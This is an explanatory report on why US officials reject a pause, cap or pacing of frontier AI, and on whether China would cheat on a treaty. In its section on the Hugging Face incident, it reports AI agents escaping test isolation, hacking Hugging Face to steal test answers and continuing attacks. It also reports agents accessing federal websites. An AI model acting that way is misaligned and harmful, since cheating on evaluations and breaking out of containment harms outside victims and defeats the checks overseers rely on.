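# US opposition to a global pause or caps on frontier AI, and the argument that authoritarian rivals would ignore them

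## What a pause, a cap and pacing would mean, and who has proposed them

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A few American companies lead the field, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Since 2023 a growing number of people have argued that frontier development should slow down or stop until developers know how to keep control of what they build. Campaigners and academics said so first, then employees of the companies, and in September 2026 several of the companies' leaders. President Trump rejected the idea, and American officials have often objected to such proposals on the grounds that China and other authoritarian states would carry on. The strength of that objection depends a lot on the proposal, because the proposals ask for quite different things.

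### What each measure forbids

Most of the proposals target training, the stage at which a company makes a model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but it appeals to policymakers because frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips, which inspectors can count.

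A pause is a halt to training above some level, either for a set time or until certain conditions hold. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. A lab observing that pause could still have sold and studied GPT-4 and trained weaker models. Once the pause ended, it could have started training a far larger model.

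A cap is a fixed upper limit on something measurable, and it need not have an end date. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to hold off building AI smarter than humans, drafted a treaty that would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B each used four or five times the limit, so nobody could train models like them again, though people could keep using existing copies. A compute cap doesn't fix a model's capability, because researchers keep finding better algorithms and data. A 10²⁴-FLOP model built in 2028 would outperform one built in 2025, perhaps by a lot, so the draft also restricts research into AI algorithms.

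Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the US government require each company to use, for example, 70 percent of its computing power to serve outside customers and another 25 percent for safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable.

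Under a six-month pause, a company that wants to train a model at 10²⁵ FLOP would have to wait six months before starting. Under the 10²⁴ cap, it could not start while the treaty lasts, though it could apply to train smaller models. Under the 70-and-25 rule, it could start immediately, but a run that would have kept all its chips busy for one month would take twenty months.

In practice, the categories overlap. Lifland and colleagues write for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts and plans about advanced AI, and they define pacing broadly enough that their simplest option is a temporary pause. Another option would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine, which amounts to a moving cap. Their most ambitious option would cap risk itself, with outside assessors estimating how much danger each company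 creates. Their example is a limit of less than 1 percent existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) per month. A risk of 1 percent per month compounds to about 11 percent over a year.

A government can refuse one of these measures and accept another. Washington could reject a worldwide cap and still impose compute shares on American companies by ordinary law, without a foreign agreement. Amodei also rejects a pause but accepts another of these measures. In a second essay, published in November 2026, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes this line and disagrees with it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The objection about rivals is also stronger against some measures than others, because a country that delays its models by six weeks gives up six weeks of its lead,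 while one that caps itself permanently and alone eventually gives up all of it.

### From the 2023 letter to Plan A

The 2023 letter collected more than 31,000 signatures, but no pause followed. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable halt that included all the key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. Looking back, Amodei thinks the idea "made little sense" at the time because nobody could have said how to use the extra months. In his view, the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive or hack in any serious way, so studying them to solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend) would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. That view is convenient for someone who was running a lab, but it is fair to ask what the time would be for, and the more recent plans cover that question at greater length.

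In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for a stronger measure, a prohibition on developing superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports developing it. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

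Signatories disagree about what the statement calls for. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Hardin, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and merely required adequate safety measures. The statement is best described as a pause with a very high threshold and no end date. Companies could keep training models that fall short of superintelligence, and the prohibition would lift once both conditions held. The statement doesn't say who would decide whether they had been met.

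By June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written a memo proposing an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Gizmodo covered the memo in *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

The most detailed plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A" and published on 9 July 2026. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project offers it as a recommendation and expressly not as a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) highlighted its central phrase, a "verified slowdown" between the two countries. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes a pause followed by years of pacing. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and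 the whole world stops new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes more slowly, under a rule that frontier companies share their algorithms and research with one another. The companies would not share their model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, because anyone who had them could use them to run a secret project.

The AI Futures Project also considered simply stopping, which it calls Plan S. Lifland treats the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues as a version of this plan. The project worries that an AI treaty could break down, as the START agreements on nuclear weapons did after about thirty years, and that the race would then restart, possibly in worse conditions. It also worries that a longer halt would give a hidden project more time to succeed. Whether Plan S or Plan A looks better depends on how long one expects a US–China deal to hold, and on whether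 having more capable models to study in the deal's early years would help safety research or just add danger. The project leans towards Plan A, without much confidence, and thinks even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within a decade or so.

### The Hugging Face incident and the July letter

Plan A predicted strong opposition from the leading AI companies. Within three weeks, more than a thousand of those companies' employees had signed a call for tools to slow AI development, though it was much more modest than Plan A's proposal. An accident at OpenAI had strongly influenced their mood.

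In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The test was meant to keep the AI agents off the internet and mostly apart from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both barriers, built a message board, and searched other companies' systems for the test answers. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and took a limited amount of private data. The nonprofit evaluator METR investigated independently and found that about 700 agents attacked the company over six days and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

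According to OpenAI's account, 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but many kept attacking because they wrongly believed the grading program would require more. The later attacks gained them nothing. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own tests until 20 July.

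OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", though it could also be read as one badly run test, since the models were working under reduced safeguards and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Altman took it seriously. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that he had paused training at the company and told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

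In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that would let the world deliberately slow automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that "they don't want a pause". The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter.

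Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, relays a rough tally in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's, with xAI missing. The signatories also wanted different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy signed and was "not in favor of stopping". The letter had to be vague for both to sign it, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that it played down the danger. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development* reported an objection from the other side, by Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". The modesty of the request matters to the argument about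 rivals, because a government could rule out any slowdown this year and still pay for the tools, and building them gives China no advantage.

### Amodei's three steps

In early September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws issued a statement urging the labs to pace development together (New York State Assembly, 2026). On 12 September Amodei went further than the July letter and said the slowdown should begin.

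Two things had changed Amodei's mind. The first was the pace of AI progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building the next generation. This is called recursive self-improvement, and the fear is that it will outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Anthropic had reported in June that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase. This evidence is only suggestive, because writing most of the code falls short of doing most of the research. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei conceded that the damage was minimal, but argued that a more capable swarm with the same disposition could do catastrophic harm. He worried that within 6 to 12 months one might be able to take over the entire internet. He replied to those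 who saw the incident as a single company's blunder that similar, milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

His plan has three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
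2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally awkward, since competitors who agree to slow down together invite antitrust trouble, so it would need government support.
3. **Coordination with authoritarian governments.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreement with authoritarian states "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

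Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* names them as Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Altman promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI too. Hassabis said "the direction is correct" but thought parts of the plan needed another look. Satya Nadella of Microsoft liked the idea of evaluators but was less enthusiastic about the rest, warning against control by "a handful of entities".

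This was striking, but it required fairly little. The definite promises were about evaluators. Martin describes the question of speed as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none will go first without some assurance about the others. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gave them another reason not to slow down.

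Anthropic later acted alone, delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The CEO's essay also proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among them a "speed limit" on AI systems building their successors.

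### Why the dispute centres on the United States and China

Most frontier development happens in the United States and China. In his November essay, Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next contender would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Almost every plan therefore starts with the two countries and expects them to bring in the others.

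By these figures, the American lead is shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes pacing could buy for alignment work. He says a coordinated strategy could gain that time without giving up the lead, but then either China must slow down too, which would make the proposal depend mostly on its third step, or the United States must find a way to widen the gap. Lifland thinks China would have to slow down too, and he is more pessimistic about the time needed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than any American lead could cover, so he wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at a deal with China. If China turned out to be determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing.

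Export controls, the main tool for widening the gap, are already in use. They are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and some AI models to other countries. Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries* says the controls on China are meant to keep Chinese labs from training frontier models or running them at scale. Anthropic partly credits such controls for what it calls the democracies' substantial lead in computing power.

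Lifland and colleagues add that China's progress depends partly on America's. Chinese developers learn partly from American models by distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs), and Lifland and colleagues expect them to steal algorithms and models as well. If American companies moved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would slow somewhat too, with or without a treaty. How much they would slow is uncertain, and Lifland and colleagues call their proposals tentative. But if they are even partly right, a year of American pacing would shrink the American lead by less than a year.

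## The reasons American officials have given for refusing

American officials most often cite the US lead over China when asked to slow AI development. They also don't want an international body telling the United States what to do, think the warnings are overblown, suspect the AI companies' motives, and expect regulation to hurt growth. A treaty that China kept would at least partly ease the worry about the lead, but it would not address the other objections.

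### Staying ahead of China

In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI development if the technology became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then be at the mercy of Chinese AI.

By September 2026 the administration sounded more certain. On the 13th, a day after Amodei's essay, reporters at President Trump's resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was leading China and said, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Trump thought that winning would also help with the risks, but he didn't explain how or say what would count as winning.

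The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the administration's talks with China on AI, had been making a similar case for months. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In early September he said at an event hosted by the conservative outlet Breitbart that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Taken literally, that means falling behind China would be worse than any accident an American lab could have.

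House Speaker Mike Johnson said he wanted to "resist Congress jumping in and imposing some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). His reason was that "China will overlap us" (ChinaTechNews, *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). Two days later he told reporters that the country would lose "our edge to China" under a moratorium, with serious consequences for national security (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

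Vance asked Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would deal with the risks and keep the United States ahead, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). The administration was therefore open to some rules, but Curi and Caputo (2026) wrote in *Scoop* that it had "flatly rejected" the industry's calls to slow down, citing the race with China.

### Does staying ahead depend on China cheating?

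Whether a limit would cost the United States its lead depends on the kind of limit and on what China does. Suppose the lead is nine months, the middle of Amodei's range, and suppose Chinese developers advance at the same speed whatever American ones do. (They would probably slow down somewhat, for the reasons Lifland and colleagues give, so the losses below are on the high side.)

| What happens | American lead afterwards |
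|---|---|
| The United States pauses for six months alone | Three months |
| Both countries pause for six months and keep their word | Nine months |
| Both promise to pause for six months, and China secretly carries on | Three months, and Washington may not know it |
| Both countries keep to a permanent cap on training compute | Shrinks as China reaches the cap, leaving only advantages the cap doesn't cover, such as better algorithms |

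Johnson was talking about the first case. Congress can't bind China, so a moratorium it imposed would hold back only American companies, and China could continue without breaking any agreement. Vance's 2025 question also fits the first case, and arguably the third. Neither man's argument counts against a six-month pause that both countries keep.

The remarks by Trump and Bessent go further. A president who wants to win and to widen the US lead has a reason to refuse both a permanent cap and a mutual pause, even if nobody cheats. A cap would let the second-place country catch up and then forbid the leader to pull ahead again. A pause is less of a problem, because the United States would still be first when it ended, but it would delay winning, however that is defined.

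American officials usually say that America must stay ahead. Few if any say outright that a cap would be unenforceable because China would sign it, train models in hidden data centres, and evade inspectors. They may well believe that China would cheat, and some probably think it too obvious to mention, but they haven't made the case in public in any detail.

More recent statements also don't address whether anyone could catch a country cheating on a treaty. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), although the two governments had just agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. In November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue would cover model testing and serious incidents, with no commitment to slow AI development. He warned that "our interests will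 not always coincide" (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026), but countries that want different things can still sign treaties.

If engineers found a reliable way to monitor chips, officials who refuse a cap because China could evade it might reconsider, but monitoring wouldn't address the objection of those who refuse because they believe America has to win.

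### Refusing international control

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has made sovereignty his main argument. At the United Nations in September 2025, he rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He repeated the argument in February 2026 while leading the American delegation to a summit in New Delhi. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) summarises part of his speech there as "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty".

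Sovereignty here means that each country chooses and controls its own AI systems. The White House also hoped those systems would be American and presented the summit as a chance to supply them to allies. The principle therefore has a commercial side, since an international regulator might restrict products the United States is trying to sell.

When Johnson ruled out a moratorium in a conversation with reporters, he also rejected the idea of a transnational agency. Vance mocked the idea of "a one-world governance structure for artificial intelligence" on the All-In podcast (Times of Oman, *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*, 2026). Trump rejected international regulation later in September (AFP, *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*, 2026).

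This objection concerns who has authority, so it would stand even if every country kept its promises. It counts against the international organisation that Altman and Pachocki proposed in June, but much less against a deal that Washington and Beijing negotiate and check between themselves, with no agency above them. Johnson seemed to accept this when he said he was sure that Trump and Xi Jinping needed to "keep tabs and make commitments to one another".

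### Doubting the danger

Trump also denies the danger, or at least the danger the lab leaders describe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that he dismissed fears of human extinction on 10 September, before Amodei's essay came out. In Doonbeg he blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles. "It's a hoax," Trump said, adding that robots would not be taking over the world. Garekar (2026), who describes the call in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, notes that Huang also considers the risks overblown.

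That evening Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social media platform, of a "sick conspiracy against AI and Data Centers". Edelson (2026), in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*, quotes his claim that "the only one that is happy about it is China". But Curi and Caputo reported that China's foreign ministry was pushing back that same week against the American companies' calls to slow down and warning against "fear-mongering".

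Vance has been milder. He accepted that any technology carries risks but said, "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything." Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, also cites a remark from Vance's 2025 visit to Paris, when he compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword and said both were weapons that are "dangerous in the wrong hands". If that comparison is right, the main danger is that an adversary will have the better weapon, and falling behind China is itself the disaster. Amodei fears instead that nobody will be able to control the most capable systems, whichever country builds them. A larger lead over China would not obviously reduce that danger, and could increase it if the lead comes from hurrying.

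Vance kept up his theme into the autumn. Sina Finance's *万斯谈AI* (2026) reports that he said AI would not seize nuclear weapons and slaughter people as in the *Terminator* films. On 2 October he compared the excitement about AI and the attempts to regulate it to governments' response to COVID-19 (Vedomosti, *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19*, 2026). He presumably meant that governments had overreacted then and were about to again.

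Neither man offered much evidence, and events weakened their case. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed the websites of three federal agencies, in addition to the July attack on Hugging Face. AFP lists this among the incidents that had increased the pressure on Congress. A sceptic can fairly say that agents visiting websites they shouldn't is far less serious than human extinction, but it is some evidence that the danger is not a hoax. Republican leaders didn't all agree with the president. Johnson saw no need for panic, but he wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away".

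If Trump is right to doubt the danger, a limit on AI isn't worth imposing, and China's behaviour hardly matters. His doubt is therefore the broadest of the official reasons. It is also the most vulnerable to new evidence, since one serious accident could undermine it.

### Suspecting the companies' motives

David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, shaped much of the administration's policy as its "AI and crypto czar". Garekar and AFP report that he had left that post by September 2026. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) still called him a White House adviser, however, and AFP counts him among the people advising Trump.

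The day after Amodei's essay, Sacks wrote that the proposal looked like "regulatory capture", in which established companies get the government to adopt rules that newer competitors can't easily meet. He also argued that slowing down would protect the labs from lawsuits, since they "face massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. He wrote that they should "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic".

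The charge of regulatory capture fits some proposals better than others. Mandatory evaluators with offices inside every lab would be a nuisance for Anthropic and perhaps a crippling expense for a start-up. A cap on training compute would mainly restrict the richest companies, because only they train models large enough to reach it. The compute shares that Lifland and colleagues suggest would also reduce the leaders' advantage. Sacks is probably right that liability gives the labs a selfish reason to be careful. But they would face "massive" exposure only if their models could do massive damage, which is more or less what Amodei was warning about.

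Sacks expected the rules to entrench the leading companies, but Trump questioned the executives' judgement because he expected the rules to ruin them. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The two views are perhaps compatible if light rules would entrench the companies and strict ones would ruin them, but neither man drew that distinction.

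Vance's first position was close to Sacks's. In mid-September he said that companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Within days, on All-In, he had softened. He said everyone he knew had told him that Amodei was earnest, and "it's not about regulatory capture". He now complained that the labs had built a Frankenstein and then asked the government to deal with it. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said. He also complained that companies desperate to defend themselves against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models couldn't get the tools they needed.

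Vance was not alone in telling the labs to stop. Sacks told any lab that found its unreleased models frightening, "I support your decision to be responsible," and Johnson said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." These statements are hard to reconcile with the belief that the country must not slow down, because if all the leading American labs did so, China would gain as much ground as it would under a moratorium passed by Congress. The three men may not have expected the labs to slow down, since each lab is afraid of being the only one. Or they may object less to slower progress than to the government ordering it. The second explanation fits their other remarks, and it would mean that the race with China is only part of their argument.

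Officials who are suspicious of the labs would have a reason to oppose a rule written to suit Anthropic even if China fully complied with it.

### Growth and light regulation

American officials were making the economic case before the dispute over pacing began. Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden administration directive on AI oversight and told his agencies to plan for continued American dominance. The next month, at an international summit in Paris, Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Shivaram, 2025), and warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, 2025). A year later, Kratsios credited Vance with trying to move the international conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the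 India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

*America's AI Action Plan* set out the policy more fully in July 2025. Garekar describes it as a blueprint for speeding up innovation and reducing federal scrutiny. Fortune (2025) named Sacks, Kratsios and another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, as the people pressing for rapid deployment and minimal regulation. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that left companies to decide whether the government should review their new models.

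He held to that approach on September 29, when he brought the heads of the leading technology companies, including Amodei, to the White House and stressed self-regulation over government rules. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The executives signed a voluntary safety accord.

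Johnson's remarks that day contain a better argument than the slogans do. In *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), he reports a point from the meeting, that "when innovation continues, safety innovation continues as well". This argument has some merit, and it resembles Amodei's objection to the pause proposed in 2023. But continued innovation helps only if safety research keeps up, and OpenAI's Pachocki had said earlier in September that no lab had solved alignment well enough to continue scaling at maximum speed. Johnson also listed keeping the "edge over China" among the things Congress had to balance, so he didn't rely on this argument alone.

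Trump put it more briefly: "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" AFP describes an American economy that increasingly depends on growth driven by AI, so the worry is reasonable for any president, especially one facing midterm elections. Even if China kept to a cap, the United States would lose whatever growth more powerful models would have brought. The size of that loss varies a lot between measures, though. Under Lifland and colleagues' compute shares, most of the economic benefit of existing models could continue, at least for a while, but the country would give up the benefit of getting better models sooner.

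### The halt the government imposed in June 2026

In June 2026 this same administration banned two of America's most advanced models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks. Garekar reports that it did so because officials feared people could get around the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. The United States had no law specifically about AI safety, so the White House improvised somewhat by using export control law, which covers foreign sales.

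The episode differs from the pauses campaigners want. It concerned the use of two finished models, and nothing in Garekar's account suggests that Anthropic had to stop training new ones. It was also brief, so it did little to reduce the American lead. An official could consistently support it and oppose a six-month halt to training.

Still, the government stopped an American company without asking China to do the same. It acted because of what a model might make possible, the kind of reasoning Trump would call a hoax in September. Vance's complaint about access to Anthropic's defensive tools also seems a little unfair, since the government had itself cut off access to two of the company's models that summer.

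Trump may have had June in mind when he boasted on Truth Social that his administration had stopped AI "people" such as Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He wrote that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers over these companies", and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On a generous reading, he thinks the president should be able to stop AI companies case by case. That position allows for halts, but not for a treaty that would oblige a president to order one when he didn't want to, or for a standing rule that companies could plan around.

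The June ban is weaker evidence on whether Washington would be good at pacing AI development. Officials acted on a danger they could describe in existing models, whereas advocates of pacing worry about models that don't exist yet and dangers that might not be visible until after training.

### Dissent in Congress and among the public

Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, sided with the lab leaders. On 13 September he called for "decisive action now so that we can slow down", and he criticised Republican leaders for letting members go home for the last part of the month. A few days earlier, Barack Obama had urged Democrats to make AI a campaign issue, with plans for safety, children and lost jobs.

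Neither Jeffries nor Johnson proposed concrete steps. Garekar found no attempt at a comprehensive law in Congress, only loose proposals, one to address catastrophic biological and nuclear risks from AI and another to ban superintelligent AI. Even narrow technology bills have tended to fail. A member of Congress who says AI should slow down has therefore not necessarily endorsed any measure to slow it.

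The dissent comes from both parties, and not all of it rejects the argument about China. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee who chairs a group called Humans First, has become a prominent critic of the spread of data centres. She wants guardrails to protect children, workers and national security "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race".

Gold (2026) argues in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that the administration and its allies have become isolated in insisting that AI must accelerate without ground rules from governments. She writes that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", which put him at odds even with Xi.

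Public opinion has moved in the dissenters' direction. In an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64 percent said that AI was developing too fast. But the question was about speed, and these respondents may still want the United States to beat China. The poll doesn't show that most Americans would accept an international cap, especially one that China might break.

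Much of the anger is also about local effects. People in both parties complain that data centres take farmland and water and push up electricity bills, and many communities are trying to block them. State lawmakers are introducing restrictions at a record pace. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro signed an order requiring developers who seek state permits to make binding commitments on matters such as energy costs and the environment. These states and towns are acting without waiting for a promise from China. Few of the people involved set out to slow frontier AI, but enough local refusals could slow it because AI companies need data centres to train their models.

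## The argument that rivals would ignore a limit, premise by premise

American officials have rarely explained in public why an agreement with China would fail, but others have. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a safety treaty seemed "fanciful". He thought any government worried enough about AI to want a treaty would also see that economic and military dominance was at stake, and that a country a few months behind might never catch up. Each side would be tempted to break out of the deal and would fear that the other was about to. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him at length to disagree with him.

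The post also quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of the safety movement, on why nuclear deterrence is a poor model for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons, leave them in their silos and fire back if someone attacks. Ash points out that safety advocates regard building superintelligence as equivalent to firing it. A country that kept its promise not to build superintelligence would have nothing to fire back with if its rival built it in secret and managed to control it.

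The full argument has four premises:

1. An authoritarian rival would refuse to join an agreement, or would join and cheat.
2. The United States would not discover the cheating in time to respond.
3. The cheat would gain a large and lasting advantage.
4. That outcome would be worse than continued competition, with all its dangers.

Therefore, the United States should accept no pause and no cap.

A government can act on these premises without being certain of them. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) opposes racing but gives an example of how a government could decide to race. Suppose American officials think that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. They also think that if America holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China builds it, which they consider just as bad. Building is then the smaller risk, even though they think China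 would probably hold back too. But an agreement is meant to lower that 20 percent. If it lowered the figure to 5 percent, the same officials should sign.

The conclusion is much weaker if any of the premises is badly wrong. If America caught cheating early, it could restart its own training and lose little. If the cheat's advantage were small or temporary, America could tolerate some cheating. And if open competition is likely enough to end in loss of control over AI, even a serious risk of being cheated might be worth taking.

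### Ignoring an agreement and hiding the violation

People often confuse two claims, that China would ignore any agreement and that nobody could tell whether China was complying. The first is about what Chinese leaders want. Relevant evidence would include their record under treaties that stopped them from doing something they wanted to do, what they offer in negotiations, and whether they have ever held back a Chinese company because its models looked dangerous. An intercepted order to keep training after signing would be close to conclusive.

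The premise that the United States could not tell whether a rival was cheating depends on what inspectors, satellites and spies can find. Relevant evidence would include how many chips a dangerous training run needs, how many of the world's chips inspectors can account for, and how often a team can hide a run during a trial inspection. The results would be much the same whether or not the government under inspection was honest. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI sits in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian systems are so alike that inspectors would have to pry into both. If so, China and the United States would have equal trouble checking on each other.

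A rival that openly ignores a limit does little harm if the United States made its own restraint conditional on the rival's compliance. The United States could carry on, having lost only the time it spent negotiating. The danger comes from a rival that signs and then trains in secret, so the argument depends on both bad faith by the rival and poor detection.

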